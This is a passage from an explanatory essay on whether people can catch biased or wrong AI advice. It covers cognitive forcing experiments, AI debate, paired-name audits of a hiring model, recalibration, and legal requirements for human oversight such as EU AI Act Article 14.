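Other evidence on whether it helps people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Perhaps it helps to revise one's own estimate. Agudo and colleagues' participants instead had to confirm or change the AI's rating, which may have made that rating their starting point again. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, however,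 people revised their own answers and still picked up the AI's bias.

Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's output may help more with detecting the AI's influence than with preventing it. If an organisation stores these early judgements, it can later count how often people switched, in which direction, and about whom. Without them, it has only the final decisions, which the AI has already influenced.

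### Making advice slower or harder to get

Pilots and surgeons use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice in an experiment with 199 Americans. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with reasons, but it got a quarter of the meals wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

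Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues analysed these last three versions as one group, and then found no significant differences between them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row follows from the other two and is not a published figure.

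| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed, on request or after own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think raised their accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people with no AI. It seems to have lowered their accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which is why the overall result hardly changed. On these figures, forcing people to think improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five (5 / (5 + 19)). It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if the errors are serious or all affect the same people.

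People were only modestly less satisfied with the forcing designs, which worked best, though Buçinca and colleagues stress that people disliked them. People rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task harder. Their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly so. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could be because trusting people check less, whatever the design.

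The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups spot the right ingredient. The harder task was to find the best substitute as well. On that task, forcing raised the score from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy such work. Among the rest, the score rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

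In daily use, people might check email during a 30-second wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies these measures to writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can lower performance and trust. The 15-minute sessions in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were too short to show whether people get used to the interruption.

### Arguments for both sides

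An AI that argued for two answers, or laid out the evidence without recommending an answer, would give people less to copy. Benk and Miller's experiment on word themes tested the version without a recommendation. It avoided the shift in people's thresholds but made people slower.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models defended opposite answers to a question about a story, and people who could not read the story judged the debate. The judges chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw no arguments. However, each question had a right answer, and the models could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story. The result may not extend to a skewed political summary, partly because two copies of one model might both leave out the same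 fact.

A simpler idea is to have users say why a suggestion might be wrong before they accept it. Doctors have long used a version of this, a rule that they must consider another diagnosis first. For AI advice, the technique is less well tested than the literature sometimes implies. For example, the 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing seems to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that it works, but none of that team's three designs asked people to do it.

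Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person would decide, the AI would point out possible human errors, and an auditor or committee would settle any disagreement. Their experiments did not test this arrangement. It would need more staff, and a skewed AI would flag decisions about some people more often than decisions about others.

### When caution does more harm than the skew

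Any safeguard that makes people trust a system less will also make them reject some good advice. Vicente and Matute found no sign of this, but they were unlikely to, because participants could do the task almost perfectly without AI. They cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

Suppose the doctor from the earlier example, who is right in 70 cases out of 100, uses a system that is right in 90, and a warning leads her to override it in 20 cases. If she picks these at random, they will contain about two of the system's ten errors. The system would have been right in 18 of them and she is right in 14, so four fewer patients get a correct diagnosis because of the warning. Assuming she is still right 70 per cent of the time, overriding improves accuracy only if the 20 cases contain more than six of the ten errors, which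 is more than three times the number expected by chance.

A trial of a safeguard should therefore report what happens when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues' participants showed some ability to distinguish the two cases, since they gained more on wrong suggestions than they lost on right ones. A warning that lowered trust equally for all suggestions would not help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, even if it reduced the number of copied errors.

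### Comparing errors between groups

A hospital that holds its patients' records can look for a skew directly. Suppose that a program predicts stays one day too short for patients over 80 and is right on average for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 2 days in both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the hospital needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 63

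patients in each group. A large hospital may discharge that many in a week. A nurse who sees ten patients over 80 in a year would need more than six years.

Comparing a system's outputs with outcomes reveals a skew only if the outcome measures what the outputs are supposed to represent. Obermeyer and colleagues found the skew in the health-risk score because they compared the scores with how ill patients were. If they had compared the scores with medical costs, they would have missed it. Some decisions also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A lender can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, so the comparison covers only the applicants who were accepted.

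### A paired-input audit

An auditor can test a system by changing one attribute of the input and keeping everything else the same, without waiting for outcomes. Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending out matched job applications under different names.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 real applications and runs each through a language model twice, once with a German name and once with a Turkish one. Applicants who score at least 70 get an interview. These are the results:

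| | Turkish name passes | Turkish name fails |
|---|---|---|
| German name passes | 560 | 50 |
| German name fails | 20 | 370 |

The name made no difference to the result in 930 cases, so the evidence comes from the other 70. Language models can give slightly different scores to the same text, so some applications near the threshold would pass once and fail once by chance. But chance should favour each name about equally often, giving about 35 cases each way. The standard deviation of the split is √(70 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.2, so 50 cases favouring one name is 3.6 standard deviations from an even split. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 audits.

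The pass rates are 61 per cent with German names and 58 per cent with Turkish ones. Pairing removes the variation caused by other differences between applicants. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 German applicants with 1,000 different Turkish applicants, the same gap would not have been significant because of that variation. She would have needed roughly 4,200 applicants in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

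It also hides much of what she might want to find. If the model marks down foreign degrees or employment gaps, and Turkish applicants have these more often, the audit still shows no difference, because both copies of an application contain the same degree and the same gap. The health-risk score is the extreme case, because it did not use race. Changing a patient's race would not have changed any score, so the program would have passed the audit.

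A paired test would also miss a skew that affects everyone, such as a preference for confident prose. It covers only the model, so it would not show whether recruiters follow the scores for some applicants and correct them for others. Agudo and colleagues complain that audits usually ignore how people use a system.

### Correcting a known skew

Once someone has measured a skew, the repair can be simple. Recalibration adjusts the outputs to offset the known error, so users don't have to do anything. Weather services already correct their forecasts for past errors, and a hospital could add a day to predictions that are a day too short.

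However, a correction based on the overall average can leave a skew between groups in place. Suppose the program's predictions are two days too short for a fifth of patients and half a day too long for the rest. The average error is zero (0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5), so recalibrating on all patients would change nothing. The hospital has to correct each group separately, which requires knowing which patients belong to each group and having enough recent cases from each. It must also repeat the work whenever the developer changes the model.

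A developer can make these checks easier by disclosing what it trained the model to predict. An auditor of the health-risk score who read "This score predicts next year's costs" would have known exactly what to question. The disclosure might not have changed doctors' decisions, because warnings have a mixed record and explanations did little to help the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues tested.

Independent audits also depend on someone having access and a reason to look. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The required audits compare how often the software selects people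 from different groups, but do not check whether it judges those people correctly.

### Requiring a human in the loop

Many laws rely on a person to review an AI system's recommendations. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

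The article does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Requiring people to be aware of AI errors may not be enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85 per cent of the warned users said they had noticed the AI making errors, yet as a group they copied about a third of the errors. Vicente and Matute also point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision or the skills a supervisor needs.

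Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. They cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Neither figure proves that officials accept its assessments without scrutiny. A careful official would also agree with most assessments if most were right. Inmates classed as high-risk may still reoffend much more often than the rest, so the label could be useful even though most of those given it did not reoffend. However, the procedure does favour agreement, because a second person must approve any change to the risk level.

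Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies also cause harm, because a government can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and the software company. Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable and that their planned form of oversight works, then get public approval before using the algorithm.

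Human reviewers can catch errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. With full automation, nobody would have been there to override the wrong scores. A reviewer can also hear facts that the system never received, and gives the person affected someone to appeal to.

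Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different errors. The screening staff could compare a strange score with the report in front of them. If the scores are a few points too high for every poor family, no single score looks strange, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time has little reason to object. Green's criticism is therefore stronger for skewed systems than for systems that make occasional large mistakes.

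His demand for evidence that oversight works is also practical. Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the real bags and counting how many the screeners catch. A welfare agency could similarly mix altered scores into its reviewers' files, provided it removed them before they affected anyone. By varying the size of the errors, it could find out how large one has to be before reviewers notice. To detect smaller errors, it would need somebody to compare the scores across groups.
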